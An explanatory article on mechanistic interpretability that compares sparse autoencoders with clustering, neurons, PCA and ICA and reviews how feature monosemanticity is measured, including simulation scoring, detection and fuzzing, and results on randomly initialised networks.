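# Monosemantic and compositional features: sparse autoencoders compared with clustering

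## What is being compared, and what is the claim?

Sparse autoencoders and clustering are two ways of dividing a neural network's internal activity into units that a person can label. Researchers use them in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Both methods take vectors of numbers recorded while the network runs and return unlabelled units. Clustering puts each vector into one group, whereas a sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of several parts. In his research agenda *Sparsify* (AI Alignment Forum, April 2024), Lee Sharkey argued that sparse autoencoders do well at giving short descriptions in words, partly because their parts combine and clusters do not.

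### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each image, or each token of a text (a word or a piece of one), a layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In InceptionV1, an image classifier often used to test interpretability methods, the activation entering one of the last layers has 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 numbers. A neuron is the unit that produces one entry of an activation, and that entry is high for some inputs and low or zero for others.

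The simplest way to explain a layer is to label its neurons one at a time. A researcher finds the inputs in a large dataset that activate a neuron most strongly and writes down what they share. If they share one concept, meaning a property that a person can recognise across inputs, such as "dog nose" or "the colour red", the neuron is monosemantic. Often, though, a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and no short label fits it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in InceptionV1 that responds most strongly to dog noses, metal poles and maybe boats. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one in a language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

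The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed combination of neurons, for example 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if d is large, it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. An activation along one of these directions also has a small component along its neighbours, which is called interference. Each neuron takes part in many directions, so it responds to many concepts.

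A network can work despite the interference because neurons have thresholds. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. In an example from Black and colleagues, one neuron stands for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another for dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, their contributions to a later "car" neuron add up and push it over its threshold. A later neuron for clocks or for dumbbells gets only one contribution, stays below its threshold and outputs zero.

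*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited in the survey, found that neurons can become polysemantic even when the features do not outnumber them. The survey adds that decomposition methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

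Still, the hypothesis gave researchers a reason to stop labelling neurons and look for better units, which they call features. In the loose sense, a feature is any unit that a decomposition method finds, usually a direction in activation space with a strength for each input. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature must predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it, so that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes what the network does with that concept. Comparing methods requires only the loose definition, which leaves open whether the network relies on the unit.

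### Clustering

A clustering method assigns each activation to exactly one group and represents each group by a typical member or by the average of its members, called the centroid. The best-known algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm picks k starting centroids, often by drawing k activations at random. It then assigns each activation to the group with the nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the mean of its group. It repeats these two steps until no activation changes group.

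Suppose we have four activations, (1, 1), (2, 1), (8, 9) and (9, 9), with k set to 2 and the starting centroids at (1, 1) and (2, 1), which is a poor choice. In the first round, (1, 1) stays alone and the other three points join the second group, whose centroid moves to their mean, about (6.3, 6.3). In the second round, (2, 1) is closer to (1, 1) than to the new centroid, so it switches groups, and the centroids move to (1.5, 1) and (8.5, 9). Nothing changes in the third round, so the algorithm stops. The activation (8, 9) can now be described by its group number, and anyone with the list of centroids can look up the approximation (8.5, 9).

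K-means is designed to minimize the sum of the squared distances between activations and their centroids. Neither step can increase this sum, so the algorithm always converges, but a different start might have led to a better solution. Users therefore run it several times. Choosing k is harder. More groups always allow a smaller error, down to zero when every activation has its own group, so the error alone can't determine how many groups to use. Density-based clustering doesn't require choosing k. It groups activations that are densely packed, however many groups that produces, and treats isolated activations as outliers.

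Neither kind of algorithm labels the groups it finds. A researcher has to look at the inputs behind each group and decide what they have in common, as they would to interpret a neuron.

### Factorisation and the sparse autoencoder

Factorisation represents each activation as a weighted sum of components from a shared dictionary. This fits the idea that concepts correspond to directions because, if they do, an input that contains several concepts should have an activation close to the sum of several directions. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version of this idea, in which some concepts have a direction, but substantial evidence against the strong version, in which all of them do.

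Several older methods factorise activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires components and weights to be zero or positive, so components never cancel one another. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components whose strengths vary independently. PCA cannot return more directions than the activation has dimensions, and classical ICA assumes there are as many components as dimensions. If superposition is real, that is too few to represent every feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses this limitation before turning to sparse dictionary learning.

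In sparse dictionary learning, the dictionary may hold many more components than there are dimensions, but only a few of them may be active on any one input. Neuroscientists used this method in the 1990s to decompose photographs of natural scenes, and the components resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The classical algorithms search for the best few components separately for each activation, which takes too long for the amount of data a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network that computes the strengths of all the components in one pass.

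The SAE has two halves. Its encoder takes an activation h and computes a list of strengths z, one for each feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

Here E is a matrix of weights and b a vector of offsets, and the SAE learns both. The ReLU sets every negative result to zero, which switches those features off. The list z is longer than h, commonly by a factor of 4 to 8 and sometimes 16, so a layer with 1,000 dimensions might get a dictionary of 8,000 features. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

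ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and c is another learned offset. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. During training the SAE sees a great many activations and adjusts E, b, D and c so as to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. According to Shu and colleagues, an SAE with no penalty can reproduce its input without separating anything meaningful. They describe a trade-off in setting λ. A high λ switches off more features and loses information, while a low λ allows accurate reconstruction but leaves many features active at once, which makes them harder to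 interpret.

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reconstruct the activation exactly with strengths 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with strength 5 on the third alone. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the strengths sum to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty makes the loss lower for the second. The number of active features on an input is called L0, which is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second.

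The penalty sums the strengths of the active features instead of counting them because training follows slopes, and a count is flat except where it jumps. Using the sum has two side effects. First, if directions could grow without limit, the SAE could stretch (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 8) and cut the strength from 5 to 0.5, which would reduce the penalty to a tenth without making fewer features active. Researchers therefore usually fix every direction at length 1. The second side effect is shrinkage, where the penalty pulls strengths below their true values. With λ = 0.1, the lowest loss in the example comes at a strength of 4.95 instead of the true 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Barez and colleagues report that this original version of the SAE now serves mainly as a baseline. Newer versions avoid shrinkage, for instance by keeping the k strongest features on each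 input and setting the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

Training produces a dictionary of numbered directions without assigned meanings. Feature 4,071, for example, might be active on legal disclaimers or on text with no pattern that anyone can name, and finding out which takes separate work.

### Sharkey's three steps and four constraints

Sharkey builds his agenda on this separation between finding units and naming them, and divides mechanistic interpretability into three steps. Mathematical description breaks the network into parts, such as neurons, directions or groups, without yet interpreting them. Semantic description explains in words what each part does. Validation tests whether that explanation correctly predicts the network's behaviour. For example, if a researcher has correctly labelled a feature "noun gender", removing it should leave the network unable to choose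 the correct article for a noun. If the prediction fails, the researcher has to find other parts or a better explanation. Sharkey and colleagues kept the three steps in 2025, calling them decomposition, description and validation.

A good explanation in this sense has to be both accurate and short. A printout of all the network's weights is a perfect mathematical description, but nobody would learn anything from it, because it is enormous and has no words in it. Sharkey therefore judges methods by four quantities. Mathematical description accuracy is how closely the parts together reproduce the original network's behaviour, and mathematical description length is how many parts there are. Semantic description accuracy is how well the account in words predicts what the network does, and semantic description length is how many words or concepts that account needs. Greater accuracy usually requires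 greater length, so progress means getting more accuracy at the same length, or the same accuracy at a shorter length.

He finds the older units inadequate by these measures. Neurons give a mathematical description that is too long and a semantic description that is even longer, because each polysemantic neuron needs several labels. Directions from SVD, NMF or ICA arguably shorten the mathematical description, but he considers them polysemantic too, so the semantic description stays too long.

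His remaining verdict is on polytopes, a unit he had helped propose. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of possible inputs into a region where the neuron is on and one where it is off. Two neurons can divide the space into four regions, and more neurons divide it more finely. These regions are the polytopes. Within each polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant.

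Black and colleagues turned to polytopes because directions don't account for neurons switching on and off. Multiplying an activation by a constant leaves its direction unchanged, but can push later neurons across their thresholds and change the network's output. When they scaled up an activation from a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. Polytopes capture such effects exactly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 on-off patterns, and thirty allow more than a billion. Real networks produce fewer than the maximum, but still too many for anyone to label one by one.

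Black and colleagues clustered polytopes to get manageable units. Sharkey later writes in a footnote that clustering offered no way to factorise the network's function into components that combine, and that the mathematical descriptions were too long. He leaves open the possibility that a more compositional way of grouping polytopes might do better. The footnote explains why he discusses clustering, which is not a standard alternative to the SAE.

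### The claim for sparse autoencoders

Sharkey then relates the terms of the SAE's loss to his constraints. The reconstruction term rewards mathematical accuracy. The sparsity penalty, he writes, shortens the mathematical description, because fewer features are active on each input, although an SAE increases the number of parts in the whole network. In replies to readers, he explained that he meant a description of the network together with a dataset. Such a description must state which features are active on every input.

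Sharkey gives two reasons for concluding that SAEs perform well on semantic description length. First, SAE features appear more monosemantic than the units of the other methods known at the time. Second, "unlike clustering, they factorize the network's activations into compositional components", which yields modular descriptions, whose parts a reader can understand separately and reuse in new combinations. For example, clustering might assign the activation for a red car to a group for red cars, whereas a factorisation could write it as "red" plus "car" and use the same "red" again for a red door.

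The argument contains three assertions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

The claim that SAE features are more monosemantic rested at the time on two papers from 2023, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues. The claim is comparative, so testing it requires scoring units from several methods on the same measure of monosemanticity. Sharkey refers to "other methods" in general and does not say whether they include clustering.

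In one respect, it is true by definition that SAEs factorise activations and clustering does not, because an SAE outputs a sum and k-means outputs a group number. Calling SAE features "compositional" is a stronger claim. It implies that a feature keeps its meaning whatever other features are active, so that the explanation of several active features is the sum of their separate explanations. This property is called independent additivity. The loss function has no term for meaning, so only experiments can establish that features have this property.

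Sharkey infers from the other two assertions that descriptions in words can be short, but he concedes that he has no formal justification for this inference. Testing this claim means counting the words or concepts a description needs at a given level of accuracy.

Any of the three could hold or fail without the others. PCA factorises activations, yet by Sharkey's own account its directions are polysemantic. A cluster could stand for exactly one concept and still not combine with anything. A dictionary could consist of monosemantic features that combine perfectly, but have so many features, with such finely distinguished labels, that the description in words would be extremely long.

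## What makes a feature monosemantic, and how is that measured?

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, but people can disagree about what counts as one concept. Suppose a feature is active on pictures of dogs, cats, horses and parrots. A rater who counts "animals" as a concept would call the feature monosemantic, while a rater who counts each kind of animal separately would call it polysemantic. Both are right, because monosemanticity is relative to a set of concepts. Comparing two features therefore means little unless the raters use the same set for both.

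The set of allowed concepts also needs limits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any text description as a concept, even "water OR river". If a rater accepts labels of that kind, "dog noses or metal poles or boats" is one concept, and the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to all three counts as monosemantic. Raters therefore have to insist on short labels that express one recognisable idea, and how short is a matter of taste. Even short labels can be unclear. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003.

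### Precision and recall

Once a rater has chosen a concept for a feature, precision and recall measure how well the two match. Precision is the share of the feature's activations in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. A feature that responds to several unrelated concepts has low precision for each of them, so polysemanticity mainly lowers precision.

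In a hypothetical dataset, 1,000 passages mention a dog. A feature is active on 210 passages, of which 200 mention a dog and 10 mention some other animal. As a "dogs" feature, it has a precision of 200/210, or 95%, but a recall of only 200/1,000, or 20%. A rater who reads only the 210 active passages will accept the label without finding out that the feature misses four out of five passages that mention a dog.

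Suppose the rater now tries a broader label and a narrower one. The table also includes F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are high. The counts are invented.

| Label | Passages that fit the label | Of these, passages that activate the feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 5,000 | 210 | 100% | 4% | 0.08 |
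| dogs | 1,000 | 200 | 95% | 20% | 0.33 |
| guide dogs | 190 | 180 | 86% | 95% | 0.90 |

Precision alone favours "animals", the worst of the three descriptions. A rater can always raise precision by making the label vaguer, so recall is needed to detect a label that is too broad. Many papers swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of when the feature will be active. Huang and colleagues, for instance, use "precision" for what is called recall here.

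### Asking people

The most direct measure is to show people inputs and ask whether the label fits. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave raters a text and a label and offered four answers, ranging from "not related" to one saying that the label describes the activation of the tokens. They averaged each feature's answers over at least five texts. To cover the whole activation range, a researcher can sort a feature's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and draw examples from each. The sample must also include inputs on which the feature is inactive, or the ratings cannot measure recall.

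Most studies of image models skip these steps and show raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this ignores weaker activations and images that fit the label without activating the unit. They would rather measure the correlation between the label and the activation over every image in the dataset, but estimate that this would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. They instead use a sample weighted toward the images likely to affect the result, then correct for the uneven sampling. This needs about a thirtieth as many ratings as uniform sampling.

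Human error is a further problem, especially for rare concepts. In a trial with five neurons that had clear concepts, such as "lizard", crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that error rate, if a concept appears in one image in 100, a single worker's "yes" is correct only about 6% of the time, because most "yes" answers come from mistakes on the other 99 images. If three workers all say "yes", they are right about 75% of the time, assuming that their errors are independent.

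People can also judge a unit without any label. In an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), which Oikarinen and colleagues describe, raters studied the images that activated a unit most and least, then predicted whether another image would activate it strongly. If raters predict correctly, the images that strongly activate the unit share something people can see. The test does not establish what they share or how narrow it is. For example, someone who thinks a "dogs" unit responds to animals will still choose correctly whenever the alternative is a picture of a building.

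### Simulation scoring

A dictionary can have millions of features, too many for people to rate, so researchers often leave the job to language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced simulation scoring for this purpose in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a page of course notes, describe the procedure:

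1. Run 50,000 texts through a small language model, GPT-2 XL, and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most.
2. Show these texts and the neuron's activations to a larger model, GPT-4, which writes a short label.
3. Give the label to another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts from it how active the neuron will be on each token of a text.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

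Because neurons are rarely active, a small random sample of texts may contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, called top-and-random sampling. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may be polysemantic or GPT-4 may have missed the concept.

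### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the simulator's numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions, which take less compute. One language model writes a label from 40 short texts that activate the feature. A second model, the scorer, receives the label and a shuffled set of new texts. In detection, it predicts which texts contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and it classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. The test set for each feature has 100 texts that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. The score is the proportion of correct answers, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

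For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. Human ratings of 81 labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This agreement is decent, but too weak to establish whether a particular feature is monosemantic.

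Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely for the same feature. One feature was mostly active on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because...", and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could check that the marked "is" was such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because the label said too little about which sentences activate the feature.

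The even split between active and inactive texts also makes labels look better than they are. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and the scorer is right about 90% of the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.90. Out of 100,000 texts, it would judge 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones to fit the label. Fewer than 1% of those texts would activate the feature.

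### Strong and weak activations

A feature may look monosemantic at its strongest activations but less so at weaker ones. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a labelling model given only the texts with the strongest activations described a feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given texts from across the whole activation range, it produced a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The second label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93, but it describes a less monosemantic feature, unless the rater counts "words that begin with buff" as one concept.

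Sampling from the whole range of activations does not always improve the label. For another feature, the labelling model wrote a label about food and leftovers when given the strongest texts, and this scored 0.89. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, apparently because the weaker activations obscured the pattern.

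*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar problem in a multilingual setting. Median scores were 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, but the labels mainly described the strongest examples, which came from one or a few languages, and missed weaker activations.

### Labels that are too broad

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A useful score should be higher for the correct label than for either of these.

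Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether 18 measures could detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They started with units whose correct concept was known and a list of the inputs that contained it. In the missing-labels test, they deleted about half of the list at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs to imitate a label that is too broad. To pass, a measure's score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests.

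Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, and two others that combine precision and recall. The share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label, which is what crowd workers usually assess, never dropped when the label became too broad. Correlation dropped for 99.9% of units when inputs were sampled uniformly, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. The weakness in simulation scoring therefore comes largely from the choice of texts. Balanced accuracy, which is in effect what detection and fuzzing measure when half of the texts are active, dropped for 54% of units. These labels were broadened artificially, through random additions, but real broader categories gave almost the same results.

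Huang and colleagues explain why the choice of test texts matters so much. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in the test texts. If it occurs in one text in 1,000, five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

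They then checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, a language model wrote sentences that fitted the label, and the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels (recall), and the labels fitted only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (precision). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday. These labels were among the best-scoring in the network, so a high simulation score is weak evidence that a unit is monosemantic.

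### The influence of the labelling model

An automated score depends on the feature, on the model that writes the label and on the model that applies it. Paulo and colleagues found that larger labelling models got higher scores, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and both did about as well as a person. Using a smaller model to apply the labels lowered the scores. For the same labels, simulation scores were also higher on average when Claude was the simulator than when Llama was. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same models and sampled texts in the same way.

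The labelling model can also miss a concept that appears in a feature's effect on the output rather than in the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.60. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, but detection and fuzzing use only the input.

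Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test features without using written labels. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, ask for ten similar ones, and measure the share of the new texts that activate it. They call this share sensitivity, and it is a kind of recall. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

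The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which was which. People rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the quality of the imitations.

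Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages exclude rare features and features that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the sample in the largest SAEs. The method also cannot detect when a concept is broader than the 15 examples. If a feature's examples are all about guide dogs, the new texts will be too, so its score will not drop if it fails to activate on texts about other dogs.

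### Single tokens and untrained networks

The easiest feature to label is one active on a single token, such as "the". It has high precision and a short label, but it reveals little about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how far such features can raise the scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

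In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, though the gap was wider in the smaller Pythia models. Scores fell nearly to chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the procedure does not score everything highly. Paulo and colleagues had likewise found that an SAE with random weights scored only about 0.55. Fuzzing can therefore show that an SAE has learned nothing, but it may not show when the underlying network is untrained.

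Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it stayed low, so their features were mostly active on one or a few tokens. Those features may well be monosemantic, since a random network still gives each token a consistent vector that an SAE can pick out. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely score a randomised copy of the network alongside the original, and separately measure how abstract the features are.

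## Are sparse autoencoder features more monosemantic than neurons and other directions?

In April 2024, the evidence that SAE features are more monosemantic than other units came from two studies of small language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, compared SAE features with neurons and found the features much more monosemantic. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also tested random directions, PCA and ICA. The SAE features were much more monosemantic in the network's early layers, but there was almost no difference in the last. Researchers have since compared SAEs with newer methods and tested what happens when the network or part of the SAE is random.

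### Neurons

Neurons are an easy baseline to beat because language model training doesn't reward monosemantic neurons and sometimes rewards polysemantic ones. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model whose single neuron is either on or off. The text has four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, but in the other three contexts it must divide its prediction among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always divides its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition. An SAE minimises squared error instead, which doesn't necessarily create the same pressure towards polysemanticity.

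For their main comparison, Bricken and colleagues used a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with one layer. Its MLP, the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons, had 512 of them. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on 8 billion activations of these neurons, and excluded 460 features that were never or almost never active. One author then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from 11 equal intervals that covered each unit's whole activation range. He scored each interval on how confident he was in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit made more likely. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

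The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is very large, and sampling the whole range of activations avoids a common weakness of such studies. But one of the paper's authors gave all the ratings, so they reflect one person's view of what counts as a single concept.

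Automated tests gave the same ranking. In simulation scoring with Claude, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, features scored higher than neurons. In another test, Claude used a unit's label to guess whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance. An SAE receives no data about how the network later uses its activations, so its training objective can't explain why a label based on a feature's inputs also predicts the feature's effect on the output.

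Even so, Bricken and colleagues did not believe their features were completely monosemantic. The explanations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones, and the team suspected that the weak activations concealed some polysemanticity.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than the one-layer transformer. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has no neurons, so they used neurons from the MLPs of earlier layers as the baseline. They compared 100 random features from an SAE with about a million features against 100 random neurons. In simulation scoring with Claude 3 Opus, the features scored significantly higher on average. The features were also more specific, on a scale from 0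 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text).

Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAE features merely copy individual neurons, which would make the SAE of little use. They correlated a random subset of features with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the highest correlation with any neuron was 0.3 or less.

Their specificity scale measures only precision. Recall was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about each concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. The comparison with neurons therefore shows that features respond to fewer unrelated things, but it provides little evidence about how much of each concept they cover.

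Similar claims exist for images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which needs no written labels. It measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another, with more weight on strong activations. A separate image model computes the similarity, so the score depends on the choice of model. The score is closer to precision than to recall, since a unit that responds only to brown dogs on grass can score very well while missing most dogs. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists two further measures, including the Feature Monosemanticity Score, and proposes one that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model.

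More recent work has questioned the size of SAEs' advantage over neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs with units that the network already has. In the key-value view of an MLP, a neuron's incoming weights are a "key" that determines which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights are a "value" that it adds to the residual stream. "Nearly as interpretable" implies a much smaller gap than the medians of 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons in the one-layer transformer. The two results come from different networks and measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but that larger gap is a poor guide to the gap in other networks.

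### Random directions, PCA and ICA

A large advantage over neurons does not establish that SAEs are needed, because some simpler way of choosing directions might work just as well. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters and six layers, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on each layer and compared 150 features with the same number of units from each of four alternatives:

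- the individual entries of the residual stream
- random directions
- PCA directions
- ICA directions

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation scoring with top-and-random sampling. GPT-4 wrote the labels and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations.

SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, counting from 0, ICA was about level with the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE's improvement was minimal. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, and that some are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. That could explain the low scores in these layers, but it does not show that the SAE features there were better than the ICA directions.

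The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The paper lists the first five features of layer 1 in an arbitrary order, so nobody selected them for quality. They scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. The highest-scoring label describes activation on the number 5, with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns. Most people would call that more than one concept, so a higher score did not always mean a more monosemantic feature.

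SAE features might have had an unfair advantage because they are rarely active. An unrestricted PCA direction is active on every input on one side of a plane through the origin, whereas an SAE feature is active only beyond a threshold. A unit that responds only to extreme inputs may be easier to label, whatever its direction. Cunningham and colleagues therefore kept only the K strongest PCA or ICA directions on each input, with K equal to the average number of active features in an SAE of the same size. This restriction removed only a small part of the SAE's advantage. They did not apply it to random directions, and that omission mattered later.

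Scoring with random fragments alone lowered every method's scores, but the SAE still scored highest, especially in the early layers. Its advantage did not depend on a large dictionary either. SAEs with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well per feature, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. This fits slightly poorly with the usual explanation that SAEs do better because they have room for all the concepts in superposition.

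ICA was the best of the alternatives, and it might have done better with more data. Because it converges slowly, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million activations, whereas they trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million.

The individual entries of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, so a feature can be more interpretable than those entries without being more interpretable than neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to the MLPs, where the neurons are, many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were never active. In one SAE with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might have been active enough to score.

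These scores don't measure what an SAE leaves out. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The SAE had lost information that the model needed, and its features may have looked cleaner partly because it left out the hardest material.

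### Newer factorisations

Newer factorisations differ from SAEs in how they constrain the features or in what they reconstruct. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) to decompose the activations of an MLP. It collects the activations for n inputs as the columns of a matrix A and approximates it as a product:

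A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, and each column of Y lists how strongly every feature contributes to one input. The strengths in Y cannot be negative, but the entries of Z can, which is why the method's name includes "semi". This resembles an SAE's decoder, but the method also encourages each feature to involve only a few neurons, so a researcher can see which neurons work together.

Transcoders also use a sparse dictionary, but they are trained to predict the output of a part of the network, such as an MLP, from its input, using a few active features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that these features are more interpretable than those of SAEs. Since transcoders are also sparse factorisations, this result does not favour neurons or PCA over sparse dictionaries. It suggests that sparse dictionaries work well but that reconstructing activations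 may not be the best way to train them.

### Random networks

All of these comparisons assume that a high interpretability score reflects something the network has learned. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks cast doubt on this. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, SAEs scored about as well on the random versions as on the trained one. They made the random versions in three ways: redrawing all the weights with the same mean and variance as in the trained network, redrawing all the weights except the trained token embeddings, and using Pythia as it was before training.

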